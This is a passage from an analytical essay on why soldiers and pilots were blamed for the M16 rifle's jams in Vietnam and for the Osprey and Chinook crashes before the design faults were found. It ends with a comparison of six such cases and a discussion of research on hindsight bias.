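In those trials the M16 had 11.15 stoppages per 1,000 rounds, while a Colt automatic rifle, basically the same weapon with a heavier buffer, had 3.02. A soldier who fired 200 rounds could expect about two stoppages with the M16 and fewer than one with the Colt. The samples were small, and one M16 was unusually bad, but Frankford's separate firings confirmed that ball powder raised the rate of fire and the number of malfunctions.

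Colt's, which made the M16, had recognised the higher rate of fire by September 1965 and proposed the heavier buffer in January 1966, but rifles with the new part did not leave the factory until December. Until then the company's acceptance tests had used only the tubular powder, so they could not reveal the trouble soldiers had with ball powder. In spring 1964 Colt's had also obtained permission to deliver rifles that fired at up to 900 rounds a minute, although the committee that agreed had no test results to support its decision.

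### The chamber and the cleaning brush

The rifle's chamber was plain steel, without chrome plating to protect it from rust. According to a HistoryNet review of a book on the rifle, unplated chambers corroded rapidly in Vietnam's heat and humidity however often soldiers cleaned them. Rust leaves pits in the steel, and a brass case that swells into the pits is harder to pull out. Cleaning can't remove the pits, so a careful soldier could inherit a rifle already ruined by a previous user's neglect or by a wet season in the field. The pits were what James Reason calls a latent condition, and the next soldier might be blamed for them.

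The cartridge case could make this worse. In October 1964 Frankford found that the hardness of the brass contributed significantly to some malfunctions. The Army had long controlled hardness in the M14's cartridges, but the project manager saw no need to do so for the M16. In 1968 the panel listed poor control of hardness among the causes of failures to extract, along with pitted chambers, defective parts and inadequate maintenance.

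Keeping the chamber clean required a special brush. The project manager told two Army headquarters this in June 1963, but the Army did not award a contract for the brushes until May 1966. In February 1968 some riflemen still had none, even though there were enough in the country. HistoryNet adds that cleaning rods, which soldiers used both to clean the barrel and to clear a stuck case, were scarce and that the early aluminium ones broke easily.

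The panel records an equipment manual in 1964 and a series of leaflets on care from October 1966, so HistoryNet is also wrong that no cleaning instructions appeared until mid-1967. But the panel also found that the manuals contradicted one another, and that the Army had shipped rifles without manuals because of how one command read a regulation.

In early 1966 the Army gave infantrymen bound for Vietnam as little as eight hours of training with the M16, and many men got none. The 196th Infantry Brigade received its rifles only ten days before it deployed. The sergeants and officers who were supposed to inspect the rifles often knew no more about them than their men did. The M16 had also arrived with a reputation for needing little maintenance.

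### What the investigators said about cleaning

The first technical team from the Army Weapons Command worked in Vietnam from October to December 1966, under Lieutenant Colonel Herbert Underwood. It concluded that the malfunctions were mainly due to inadequate cleaning, improper lubrication and worn parts. It found real operator errors: rifles with too much oil, carbon in the chamber, grit in the magazines and 21 cartridges in magazines made for 20. The team also reported shortages of manuals, cleaning equipment and spare parts, but the Army's main response was a campaign for better maintenance.

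Another team's visit in April and May 1967 provided a rough check on that diagnosis. The team examined large numbers of rifles and found that maintenance and the supply of cleaning materials had improved considerably. The main remaining problem was barrel damage from pitted chambers and copper left by bullets. The team estimated that 10 per cent of the M16s in Vietnam would need a new barrel every three months. It recommended chrome-plating the chamber, which Colt's had proposed that April.

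Better maintenance probably did reduce jams, as later surveys reported. But rifles with the heavier buffer started coming off the production line in December 1966, just as the cleaning campaign began. As with the Liberty ships, two remedies arrived together, so the surveys could not show how much each had contributed.

Investigators continued to emphasise cleaning. Between 22 August and 6 September 1967, a Defense Department team collected questionnaires from 1,585 men armed with the M16. It attributed extraction failures to dirty or corroded cartridges and "improperly maintained chambers." A questionnaire cannot show whether a chamber rusted because a soldier neglected it or because the steel had no plating. Lawrence Hadzima, writing on a web page that reprints part of the congressional hearings, says that soldiers whose rifles still jammed with the new buffer were again told they had not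 cleaned their rifles properly. He gives no evidence of how common this was, and he overstates his case by blaming the powder alone.

### The Ichord subcommittee

The complaints reached Congress through soldiers' families. According to *23 May This Day in US Military History*, a post on a military networking site, Representative James Howard read a letter to the House in May 1967 from a Marine who claimed that almost all the Americans killed in the battle for Hill 881 had died because their M16s jammed. The Marine could hardly have known this about every death. Mark Carlson writes that "scores, perhaps hundreds" of men died because of the rifle, a range too wide to be a count.

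The House Armed Services Committee had already appointed a special subcommittee under Richard Ichord, a Democrat from Missouri. Its *Hearings before Special Subcommittee on M-16 Rifle Program* (1967) ran from 15 May to 22 August. In June the members spent a week in Vietnam, visiting two Marine divisions and parts of five Army divisions. Two colonels who recorded the results said that at least half of the men interviewed had had serious malfunctions, mostly failures to extract, and about half would have preferred the M14. The men were not a random sample, and the colonels could not link the jams to any particular lubricant or make of ammunition.

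The Defense Department acknowledged a "serious increase in frequency of malfunctions" on 28 August. TIME's *Defense Powder Pains* reported that soldiers' poor maintenance caused only some of the rifle's troubles and that the powder was the root of the others. It also said that the department had ordered modifications to all the services' rifles, including about 135,000 in Vietnam.

The subcommittee published its conclusions in October as the *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967). It agreed that cleaning was of the utmost importance, but said that equipment shortages and a lack of training had contributed to the malfunctions, and that commanders had neglected to supervise maintenance. It named ball powder as the major cause. *The AR-15 … the M-16* recounts that the subcommittee concluded that officials' failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal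 negligence."

The U.S. Army panel accepted the findings on cleaning equipment, training and supervision. It also agreed that ball powder accounted for most malfunctions overall, but denied that it caused the most serious kind, failure to extract. In the panel's compilation of test results, these failures fell sharply after the Army adopted ball powder, presumably because the bolt pulled harder on the cartridge case.

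This is a reasonable objection, though the panel warned that the tests differed too much for the figures to count as "hard" data, and test rifles are usually newer than rifles in the field. The panel also conceded that it had no evidence to refute the claim that more fouling led to more failures. Its reply on how the powder was chosen is much weaker, because it rejected the subcommittee's finding that test data did not support the change while admitting that nothing in the record showed adequate testing.

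The subcommittee made its own mistake about the chamber. It included chrome plating among the modifications it thought unnecessary and complained that plating had substantially raised the price of the rifle, though the panel gives the cost of plating as 93 cents.

### After the changes

Rifles with plated chambers appeared in September 1967. The panel reported that plating had reduced both failures to extract and the overall malfunction rate, although some lesser malfunctions had become more common. In factory tests, failures to extract rose steadily, then fell to zero in early 1968. The panel still thought the new chambers had not been in the field long enough to judge properly. The Army had earlier sent 12 of them to Vietnam for a trial, but in May 1967 a technical team could find only two and learned nothing useful from them.

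The Marines provide an imperfect comparison. They received the M16 in spring 1967, mostly without plated chambers, and reported unusually many failures to extract. A technical inspection found that about 65 per cent of their rifles were unserviceable because of pitted chambers. The Marines may have cleaned their rifles badly, but it is hard to believe that two-thirds of them were negligent enough to ruin a sound weapon in about a year.

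In January and February 1968 the panel questioned more than 2,000 men in Vietnam. About 28 per cent had received no M16 training since arriving, and 24 per cent had received none before arriving. About 23 per cent were oiling their ammunition, which all the published instructions forbade. The men said they cleaned their rifles almost every day but their magazines and ammunition only about once a week. If they were telling the truth, the remaining errors came more from ignorance than from laziness. The panel concluded that earlier surveys had emphasized how soldiers cared for the rifle, and that improving the rifle deserved equal emphasis.

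Surveys of whether soldiers liked the M16 are less useful, because a soldier could like a light rifle with a high rate of fire even if it had jammed on him. Defense Media Network reports that in the Defense Department's 1967 survey, 85 per cent said the rifle performed well and 87 per cent said they liked it. The panel also called a figure from that survey misleading, because the questionnaire had not asked the men who normally carried rifles which weapon they preferred.

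### Was the Army hostile to the rifle?

James Fallows gave the best-known account of the scandal in The Atlantic in 1981. In the excerpt that Bunk publishes, he calls the early M16 "a brilliant technical success" that bureaucratic pressures had "perverted." *The American Army and the M-16 Rifle* (2020), a reader's summary of a chapter by Fallows, says the Army modified the rifle for petty reasons. Christopher Bartocci accuses the Ordnance Corps, the branch that traditionally developed the Army's weapons, of "defiance, prejudices and outright negligence." The veteran Culver (2022), in *The Saga of the M16 in Vietnam (part 1)*, writes of a callous disregard for soldiers' lives, though he admits bitterness will affect his account.

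The early rifle was worse than Fallows suggests. According to the panel, it malfunctioned as many as 14 times per 1,000 rounds before 1962. Engineers had already spent several years fixing the rifle by the time the Army spoiled it, and their improvements reduced the rate to 3.0 in the trials of 1962 and 1963, before the change of powder. The rate was 3.4 in 1968.

Some of the hostility was real. A 1963 inquiry by the Army's Inspector General found that comparative trials of the two rifles had been fair, but that the Infantry School and Infantry Board had analysed and reported some results in ways that favoured the M14. In 1968 the Vice Chief of Staff wrote of the Chief of Ordnance's "traditional bias" against anything Ordnance had not developed, but he did so to argue that the M16 would have had worse problems if the Army had not abolished that office in 1962.

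The Army was also divided. A general had asked for the rifle, and the Infantry Board had called it a potential replacement for the M14 in 1958. Hostility does not explain the change of powder very well either, since the Army made it when the supplier could not meet the specification. Carelessness better explains the missing rate-of-fire measurements and the three-year wait for a brush. The Army regarded the M16 as a stopgap, gave it little attention, and then suddenly needed it for a war. Only two of some 250 tests took place in a tropical climate, the only climate in which soldiers had used the rifle in combat.

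### When dirt and design combine

Dirt and an unplated steel chamber caused more failures together than the sum of what each would have caused alone, so officers who blamed dirt and engineers who blamed the chamber could both be right. Suppose that a dirty rifle with an unplated chamber fails to extract 10 times in 1,000 rounds. Cleaning the rifle or plating the chamber reduces the failures to 3, and doing both reduces them to 1. An officer can truthfully say that dirt causes 70 per cent of the failures, because cleaning alone would prevent 7 of the 10. An engineer can say the same of the unplated chamber. The two shares add up to 140 per cent because half of the failures need both causes and are therefore counted in both shares.

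The choice of remedy should depend on which change would prevent the most failures given how soldiers actually behave, not on whose 70 per cent is the real one. In this invented example, if half the soldiers keep their rifles clean, the unplated rifles average 6.5 failures. Persuading every soldier to clean his rifle would reduce the average to 3, but plating the chambers would reduce it to 2 even if nobody changed his habits. With other numbers, cleaning could prevent more failures than plating. The Army could have measured the real failure rates by firing plated and unplated rifles, both clean and dirty, in a hot, wet place.

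A company commander in October 1966 could not plate his men's rifle chambers, so telling them to clean their rifles was sensible advice. The Army could order plating, buy brushes and replace buffers, so it had less excuse for treating cleaning as the main remedy. In early 1968, 16 per cent of the men questioned still reported that their rifles lacked the new buffer.

One repair can also change which repair should come next. In January 1968, a test in Panama found that a newer tubular powder from Du Pont contributed to malfunctions in the M16. The heavier buffer had slowed the rifle down, and it now needed the stronger push from ball powder. Returning to tubular powder, the obvious remedy in 1965, would therefore probably have made the rifle jam more often in 1968. The Defense Department suspended the use of Du Pont's powder in ordinary cartridges. More than half of the remaining malfunctions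 were failures to feed, which the panel attributed mainly to the magazine.

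## Pilots blamed for the Osprey crash of 2000 and the Chinook crash of 1994

Senior officers blamed the dead pilots for the Chinook crash of 1994 and the Osprey crash of 2000, and defence officials took about 16 years to correct or withdraw each finding. Nobody could question these crews, whereas soldiers whose M16s jammed could describe what had happened, and wartime pilots had told psychologists which lever they pulled by mistake.

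Investigators know how a V-22 Osprey crashed at Marana, Arizona, in April 2000, and the dispute is over who should have known about the danger. Nobody has established why a Royal Air Force Chinook flew into a hill on the Mull of Kintyre, Scotland, in June 1994.

### The crash at Marana

The Osprey has a large rotor at each end of its wing. The crew point the rotors upwards to take off and land like a helicopter, and forwards to fly like an aeroplane. On 8 April 2000 four Marine Corps Ospreys flew from Yuma, Arizona, to practise evacuating civilians, as part of an evaluation of the new aircraft. One rolled over as it came in to land at night, killing all 19 Marines aboard, including the pilots, Lieutenant Colonel John Brow and Major Brooks Gruber. Another skidded the length of a football field, according to The Seattle Times' *After deadly Osprey crashes, Marines' dream machine may face its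 own demise* (2001).

Brow's aircraft had entered a condition called vortex ring state. A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft sinks quickly with little forward speed, it catches up with the air it has just pushed down. Some of that air curls up around the tips of the blades and passes through the rotor again, forming a ring like a smoke ring. The rotor is now in air that is already moving down, so it loses lift. Adding power, the natural response, can strengthen the ring. A helicopter pilot usually escapes by flying forward into undisturbed air.

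Any helicopter can get into this state, but in most of them the loss of lift makes the whole aircraft drop. The Osprey's rotors are side by side, so one can lose lift while the other keeps it. The aircraft then rolls sharply towards the weaker side and its nose falls. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from Congress's auditors, quotes the Navy's legal investigators, who expected an ordinary helicopter to hit the ground upright, in a hard landing or a controlled crash. The Pentagon's test director wrote that an Osprey crew at low altitude might have no chance to recover.

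Brow was descending much too fast. An officer at a Pentagon briefing in May 2000, archived by the research group FAS (2000), said Brow's aircraft was at 280 feet and 37 knots, then at 245 feet one second later. That is a descent rate of 2,100 feet per minute, while the flight manual's limit was 800 feet per minute at speeds below 40 knots. The officer also said the aircraft was at 210 feet one second before impact, but no aircraft falls that far in a second, so the officer was presumably counting down to the loss of control.

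### The tests that managers cut

V-22 development test flights began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. To save time and money, managers cut one set of handling tests from 103 conditions to 49, and test crews flew only 33 of those. The 16 they missed were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavy aircraft. The set included the tests for vortex ring state, though GAO does not give a separate figure for them.

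The missing tests might have revealed the danger at a safe height. Brow was flying at 30 to 37 knots, close to one of the speeds that the test crews skipped. But his aircraft may not have been heavy enough to match the conditions of the skipped test, and a test at 40 knots would have shown the roll only if the crew had also descended fast enough.

GAO also reported that managers across the Defense Department had a reason to postpone difficult tests and say little about the results, because a programme that failed a test looked less attractive and might lose its funding.

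Brow and Gruber's manual gave the 800-foot limit, but the pilots had no adequate explanation of what could happen beyond it. The Navy's legal investigators found that the preliminary manual and the ground school gave "insufficient guidance/warning" about fast descents at low speed. The simulator could not reproduce the loss of control, so the pilots could not have learned about it there either. When officials set the limits for the trials, they knew that an Osprey might enter vortex ring state, but according to the test director they had not expected the violent roll that followed.

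A crew could also exceed the limit quickly. In one simulation, the Osprey was flying level at 39 knots when the pilot pulled the thrust lever all the way back. Within three seconds it was descending at more than 3,000 feet per minute.

Flying in formation may have added to the risk. Developers had tested it on only four flights, totalling 11.7 hours, and pilots in the same evaluation had reported two other rolls that they had not commanded. Nobody yet knew the causes, so the legal investigators could not entirely rule out that disturbed air from another Osprey had contributed to the crash.

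### How the Marine Corps divided the blame

Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, the head of Marine aviation, presented the results of the legal investigation to reporters in July 2000 (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2000). The official explanation was "human factors". DVIDS, the American military's news service, reported that McCorkle also blamed the crew of the lead aircraft for not abandoning the landing. The Marine Corps disciplined the two men for a failure in judgment and barred them from commanding an aircraft for six months. They could requalify afterwards, but Brow and Gruber had no similar way to recover their reputations.

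The case against the pilots was serious. They had far exceeded a published limit, and pilots can respect a limit without knowing what lies beyond it. Limits exist partly to keep crews out of conditions that nobody has fully explored. A Marine Corps source told Lewis, who covered the programme for FlightGlobal, that the conditions were "extreme and outside the flight envelope of any aircraft." McCorkle had said in May, in a news report that FAS (2000) also archives, that this kind of loss of lift could be common to all helicopter flight. Investigators found no mechanical or electrical failure that had contributed to the crash.

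This argument shows that the pilots made an error, but not that they knowingly took the risk that killed them. Pilots decide how much margin to leave partly by how bad a mistake would be. A pilot trained on helicopters had reason to expect that descending too fast would lead to a hard landing, and the Osprey's developers expected nothing much worse. The legal investigators themselves were worried by how "easy" it was to produce the conditions for uncontrolled flight.

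Two crews got into trouble on the same night, but their errors were hardly independent. A pilot in formation tries to stay with his leader, so if the leader descends too fast, the pilot behind him probably will too. The pair of errors is therefore weaker evidence of a defect in the aircraft than it might seem.

Before the end of the year, a fourth Osprey crash killed four more Marines in North Carolina. One of them was among the best Osprey pilots, and The Seattle Times reported that suspicion then shifted to the aircraft. Admiral Dönitz had drawn a similar conclusion when his best U-boat captain's torpedoes failed. The reasoning is weaker for the Osprey, because a mechanical failure in one crash is not evidence of a mechanical failure in another.

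### The Deputy Secretary's letter of 2016

Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina took up the pilots' case after Gruber's widow, Connie, wrote to him. Jones (2013) told the House in *Clearing the Names of John Brow and Brooks Gruber* that the Marine Corps had given the pilots partial blame. According to The Hill's *The 13-year wait for 2 widows and a congressman*, the original news release gave them primary blame. The release could easily have left that impression even if the full investigation was more careful.

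Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, reviewed the earlier investigations and answered Jones in 2016. Alert 5's *Robert Work agreed that V-22 pilots were incorrectly blamed for crash* (2016) quotes the main passages of his answer. Work disagreed that the pilots' "drive to accomplish the mission" was "the fatal factor". According to Space War's *Lawsuit seeks records regarding 2000 V-22 Osprey crash*, he also wrote that human factors "undoubtedly contributed", but that the V-22's development had had deficiencies.

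People have often read too much into the letter. Marine Corps Times' *The long lonely battle to vindicate two dishonored military pioneers* (2016) describes it as absolving the two men. The Hill reports more accurately that Work found them not solely responsible. Work rejected the claim that one human failing caused the crash, but he did not say the pilots had flown correctly.

The change still mattered to the families. In a newspaper interview summarised in Fox News' *Pilots' widows say they're vindicated by new Pentagon letter*, Connie Gruber said she had lived for years with the idea that the two pilots had caused the deaths of 17 other Marines.

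Much of the evidence against such a simple verdict had been public since February 2001, when GAO published its account of the cancelled tests and the thin manual. In POGO's *Pilots officially cleared of responsibility in V-22 crash*, Jones gives his opinion that the services had kept the old finding out of arrogance or to protect somebody, but the letter does not show that he was right about the motive.

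### Later reviews of the Osprey

A panel appointed by the defence secretary to review the V-22 recommended using new tests of fast descents to revise the aircraft's limits, procedures and manual, according to its report in the FAS archive. The Navy resumed flying in May 2002 and made those tests the first priority.

More recent official criticism has concentrated on mechanical faults, which played no known part at Marana. After eight American airmen died in an Osprey crash off Japan in November 2023, the House Oversight Committee (2023) wrote that faulty gearboxes had caused several crashes. It cited the Pentagon's inspector general on engine failures, poor visibility and the possibility that a redesign would not correct long-standing problems. The committee counted over a dozen crashes and more than fifty deaths since 1992, but noted that some other military aircraft were considered statistically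 more dangerous. In February 2026, Moldafsky (2026, *Osprey Aircraft*) told Congress on behalf of its auditors that the programme needed more safety oversight and better information sharing.

Knowing that a gearbox had a fault is not enough to judge how well a crew handled it, just as a pitted chamber was not enough to tell whether a soldier had cleaned his rifle.

### The Chinook on the Mull of Kintyre

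On 2 June 1994 the Chinook ZD576 left Aldergrove in Northern Ireland for Fort George, near Inverness. It carried four crew and 25 passengers, all members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence services. The helicopter hit a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre at 810 feet, killing everyone aboard. The fullest account is *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), an independent review for the British government.

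The Chinook had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder. It had struck the ground more than once and burned, so investigators could learn little from the wreckage. The best evidence came from the navigation computer. About 0.95 nautical miles before impact, or roughly 20 seconds at the helicopter's final ground speed of 174 knots, a crew member selected the next point on the route, which called for a slight left turn. The helicopter did not turn. It was climbing at about 1,000 feet per minute just before impact, when its nose came up sharply in what looked like an attempt to avoid the hill.

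The Chinook had come to Northern Ireland only two days earlier. Boeing had recently upgraded it to the HC-2 standard, which had a digital system to control the engines. In 1993 testers at the Ministry of Defence's test establishment at Boscombe Down could not support the helicopter's release to the RAF, because they could not verify the engine software, whose performance was unpredictable. They called the risk "unquantifiable". To reduce it, they recommended extra checks before flight, a weight limit of 18 tonnes so that the helicopter could land on one engine, and a prompt landing if an engine behaved strangely.

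The official responsible for the release made these precautions compulsory and issued an interim release in November 1993. The ministry therefore had not ignored its testers, but a weight limit makes an engine failure easier to survive without making the software more predictable.

Problems continued in service. Engines surged or shut down without a command, and warning lights came on for failures that had not happened. Most of these malfunctions occurred on the ground, but crews could not always tell which engine was faulty, and some of Boscombe Down's emergency instructions were wrong. Shortly before the accident, the testers stopped flying the HC-2. They had suspended test flights before, and Philip and colleagues say a suspension did not invalidate the clearance for RAF squadrons. Test flights resumed in October with no new restrictions.

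Some time after his conversion course, the captain, Flight Lieutenant Jonathan Tapper, told a superior that he felt unprepared to fly the new version. He asked the RAF to delay the aircraft's delivery, but the RAF refused. On the day of the flight, the older Chinook at Aldergrove was out of service.

### Absolutely no doubt whatsoever

A board of three RAF officers investigated the crash. In February 1995 it reported that the most probable cause was that the crew chose a rate of climb too low to clear the hill. It did not find the pilots negligent. Air Vice Marshal John Day and his superior, Air Chief Marshal William Wratten, then reviewed the report and concluded that Tapper and his co-pilot, Flight Lieutenant Richard Cook, had been "negligent to a gross degree."

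The RAF's rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew "only in cases in which there is absolutely no doubt whatsoever." This test was stricter than both the civil standard of more likely than not and the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because even a doubt that a jury might dismiss as speculative could prevent a finding.

The strict standard of proof came from a working party that Air Commodore Hine led in 1982 and 1983. Living aircrew could bring a lawyer, question witnesses and have the evidence heard again at a court martial, but dead aircrew had no representative and no appeal. Hine's group also wanted to take investigations away from the commanders in charge of the flying, but senior officers resisted, and the new standard was one of the few changes the group obtained. A senior officer had also told the group that some pilots were staying too long in failing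 aircraft instead of ejecting, because they expected the RAF to blame them for the loss.

Day asked for legal advice before he made his finding. A lawyer read the board's report for the first time at Day's headquarters and could not find the rule's origin. He reasoned that people are rarely certain of anything, so the standard had to be one that investigators could meet, and it could be whatever the RAF required. Philip and colleagues called this advice unclear and inaccurate. They thought the test was whether a sensible person could have any doubt, and that the board's own doubts were enough to rule out negligence.

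### The air marshals' argument

Day and Wratten argued that the pilots were already negligent when they changed the route point. The helicopter was then flying low and fast towards high ground in cloud, and any trained pilot should have slowed down, turned away or climbed steeply. Day and Wratten's case did not depend on explaining the final seconds, because in their view a later malfunction could not excuse the earlier decision. The ministry added that negligence could contribute to an accident without being its only cause.

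Several facts support them. RAF rules for visual flight required 5.5 kilometres of forward visibility at airspeeds above 140 knots, and ZD576 was doing about 150. Witnesses on the Mull reported visibility of 400 to 500 metres. A helicopter travelling at 174 knots over the ground covers 500 metres in under six seconds. The wreckage showed that both engines were working normally at the time of the accident, which counts against a lasting engine failure. The steady climb also looked like ordinary flying rather than a response to an emergency.

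But the argument depends on what the pilots could see, and the witnesses on the hill had a different view. A yachtsman saw the helicopter flying level below the cloud about two nautical miles from the lighthouse. Andrew Pulford, who had led the board, thought the cloud over the Mull was broken. Day himself conceded that the crew might have entered the cloud by accident, although he said they should then have turned away or climbed at once.

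Blaming the pilots also depends on their having been able to turn. The change of route point shows that somebody was attending to the navigation, but it does not prove that the flight controls were working. Tony Cable, the civilian engineer who examined the wreckage, found no sign of a fault that could have caused the crash, apart from a possible one in the radar altimeter. He warned that this did not prove the helicopter had been sound. The Chinook's flight controls were mounted on plates with bonded inserts, and an insert had already come loose on ZD576 a few flying hours after its upgrade. Most of the inserts were found loose in the wreckage, but Cable could not tell whether the crash had loosened them.

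Day called the crew's actions "just incredible" but declined to consider why they had acted that way, because he thought that would be speculation. This was probably his weakest point. The less likely two careful pilots were to fly knowingly at a hidden hill, the more weight he should have given to disorientation or a malfunction. Good pilots do sometimes fly into hills, so the pilots' records could not clear them, but the records were still evidence in their favour.

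His strongest objection was to the standard itself. He told the reviewers that every accident report contains caveats like Cable's, so on their reading no dead pilot could ever be found negligent. He exaggerated, because a cockpit recording and well-preserved wreckage might leave no sensible doubt, but such findings would indeed be very rare. Hine had intended them to be, and had written that boards were wrong to "fill in the gaps to support the most probable cause."

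### The inquiries after 1995

| Year | Inquiry | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Fatal accident inquiry, before a Scottish sheriff | Could not determine the cause, even on the balance of probabilities |
| 1998 | House of Commons Defence Committee | Gave no view on the cause; found the HC-2 fleet reasonably safe and reliable |
| 2000 | House of Commons Public Accounts Committee | The evidence did not justify gross negligence; assurances about the software were unconvincing |
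| 2002 | House of Lords select committee | The air marshals were not justified in finding negligence |
| 2011 | Philip review | The government should set the finding aside |

Although it came early, the sheriff's conclusion weakened the case against the pilots. Even on the ordinary civil standard of proof, which is much lower than the RAF's, he could not find that the crew had chosen the wrong rate of climb. He called the board's account a speculative leap.

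The ministry kept replying that it would reconsider if somebody produced new evidence. This did not answer the critics, who said the old evidence had never been good enough. In July 2011 the defence secretary, Liam Fox, told the Commons that the negligence findings were "no longer sustainable" and apologised to the families (Parallel Parliament, *Mull of Kintyre Review*, 2011).

### Clearing an operator and proving a defect

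Withdrawing the finding against Tapper and Cook did not show that the software had failed. In an example with invented figures, an investigator might see an 80 per cent chance that the pilots were negligent, a 10 per cent chance that the controls jammed, a 5 per cent chance that the engine software misled the crew and a 5 per cent chance of something else. A civil court would find the pilots negligent, but under the RAF's rule the investigator must clear them. The chance that the software was to blame is 5 per cent in both cases, because the standard of proof does not change the evidence. Philip and colleagues wrote that the helicopter was very likely serviceable, but that this was not certain.

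In correcting the record, Work accepted an established physical cause and reduced the pilots' share of responsibility for it, while Fox accepted that nobody knew the cause well enough to hold the pilots responsible. The Osprey's development had shown deficiencies whether or not Brow and Gruber were at fault, whereas the Chinook's software remains only one of several possible causes.

It makes sense to require much more proof to blame a dead pilot than to repair an aircraft. A false finding of negligence harms someone who cannot answer it, while an unnecessary warning in a manual does little harm. The Navy's investigators recommended new warnings about fast descents while they were still unsure how much formation flying had contributed. A ministry can likewise rewrite suspect software without proving that it caused any deaths. William Tench, a former head of Britain's civil accident investigators,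 went further in a 1986 report on the armed forces' inquiries, arguing that deciding who was negligent did nothing to prevent the next accident and made witnesses less open. In 1997, the government stopped RAF boards from assigning blame for deaths, partly because of the Chinook case.

Many of the Chinook families now want an inquiry into the helicopter itself and are asking the government to release sealed papers. They formed the Chinook Justice Campaign in 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Chinook crash bereaved secure court hearing* (2026), and it represents more than 55 relatives of 25 of the dead. The campaign's supporters say that Boscombe Down had declared the helicopter unfit to fly and repeated its concerns on the day of the crash, according to Scottish Legal News' *Chinook crash legal challenge against MoD thrown out*. The 2011 review records that the testers could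 not support the helicopter's release and later stopped flying it, which is serious but not quite the same as declaring it unfit to fly. Proof that it was unfit would still not establish that a fault caused the crash.

The campaign asked the High Court to review the government's refusal to order a new investigation. Butcher's (2026) order in *Chinook Justice Campaign -v- Secretary of State for Defence* gives the hearing date as 14 July 2026. The judge refused permission because the claim was too late, and did not rule on the families' evidence, according to West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on after High Court rules challenge*. The families' solicitor said they would go to the European Court of Human Rights. Fox, who now believes he may have been misled about the helicopter's airworthiness, supports a new review, and two members of the 2011 panel have backed a further investigation.

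## Why operators are blamed first and how this delays the diagnosis

In all six of the cases below, operators took much of the early blame, and engineers or officials later reduced or withdrew it.

| Case | People blamed | First warning | Accepted diagnosis | Delay | What settled it | How much of the blame was sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 torpedo | Submarine crews | December 1941, in combat | August 1942 (depth) to September 1943 (contact exploder) | 8 to 21 months | Firings at a net and a cliff; drop tests | Some: crews aimed badly at times, but could not have caused the defects |
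| Welded ships | Welders | January 1943 | August 1943 (hatch corners); July 1946 (final report) | 7 months; 3½ years | Study of 2,504 fractures; steel tests | Between 25 and 45 per cent of fractures |
| Wheel and flap controls | Pilots | By 1943 | 1943 (two controls); 1947 (whole cockpit) | Unknown | Comparison with the C-47; pilots' accounts | The error was real, but the layout made it likely |
| M16 rifle | Soldiers | 1966 | August 1967 | About a year | Test firings; barrel inspections; Congress | Some: dirt caused jams, often together with a bad chamber |
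| Osprey at Marana | Dead pilots | April 2000, the crash | 2000 (physical cause); 2016 (blame) | About 16 years | Review of the old evidence | Some: the pilots broke a limit without knowing the danger |
| Chinook on Kintyre | Dead pilots | 1993, from testers | None; finding withdrawn in 2011 | About 16 years | Review of the standard of proof | Unknown |

The delay runs from the finding against the pilots to its correction in the two crashes, and from the first warning in the other cases. Which event counts as the first warning is partly a matter of choice. For example, torpedoes had already come up with mud on their heads in a 1938 exercise off Coronado. If that was the first warning, the depth fault took about four years to find instead of eight months. The mud looks like an obvious warning now because everyone knows that the torpedo ran deep, but the officer who investigated in 1938 also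 had signs of poor maintenance to consider.

### What people think they would have foreseen

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reported three experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of it. In the first, more than 300 students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some students learned no outcome. The rest read an extra sentence presenting one of the four outcomes as true, which was false for three of the four groups.

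English-speaking students who learned no outcome gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, people who read an outcome rated it more likely than people who learned no outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group of students, those who believed the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the surprise at Pearl Harbor, that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". Knowing the outcome has probably also made the mud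 on the torpedoes seem more important.

It can be reasonable to think an outcome more likely after it happens, because the outcome may reveal something about how such events work. But it is a mistake to suppose that people could have known it beforehand. In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and then tried to answer as they would have without it. On average they still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who had not known it. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed higher ratings for it, by 8.7 points, than those who had not.

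An investigator who asks what a dead pilot should have foreseen faces much the same task as the students in the third experiment. But the effect was modest, a shift of about ten points, and only 2.1 per cent of the students who read an outcome in the first experiment called it inevitable. An effect of that size cannot by itself explain why Air Vice Marshal Day had no doubt that the Chinook's pilots were at fault.

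Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), by Chen and colleagues, closely repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, puts the average effect at 0.60 standard deviations. According to another entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40. But in *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 preprint, Seda and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. All their comparisons combined gave an effect of only 0.12. The database lists another failed replication from 2024, but it may be the same study, because it also looked at depressive symptoms and reports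 its result in almost the same words.

The bias also seems to depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people put the probability of the actual outcome at about 61 per cent with hindsight instructions and 50 per cent with foresight instructions. Those who began with hindsight instructions dropped to 49 per cent when given foresight instructions, so they set the outcome aside much better than Fischhoff's students had. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome, but they rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it. Hindsight bias is probably real, but investigators who ask separately what people could have known at the time may avoid much of it.

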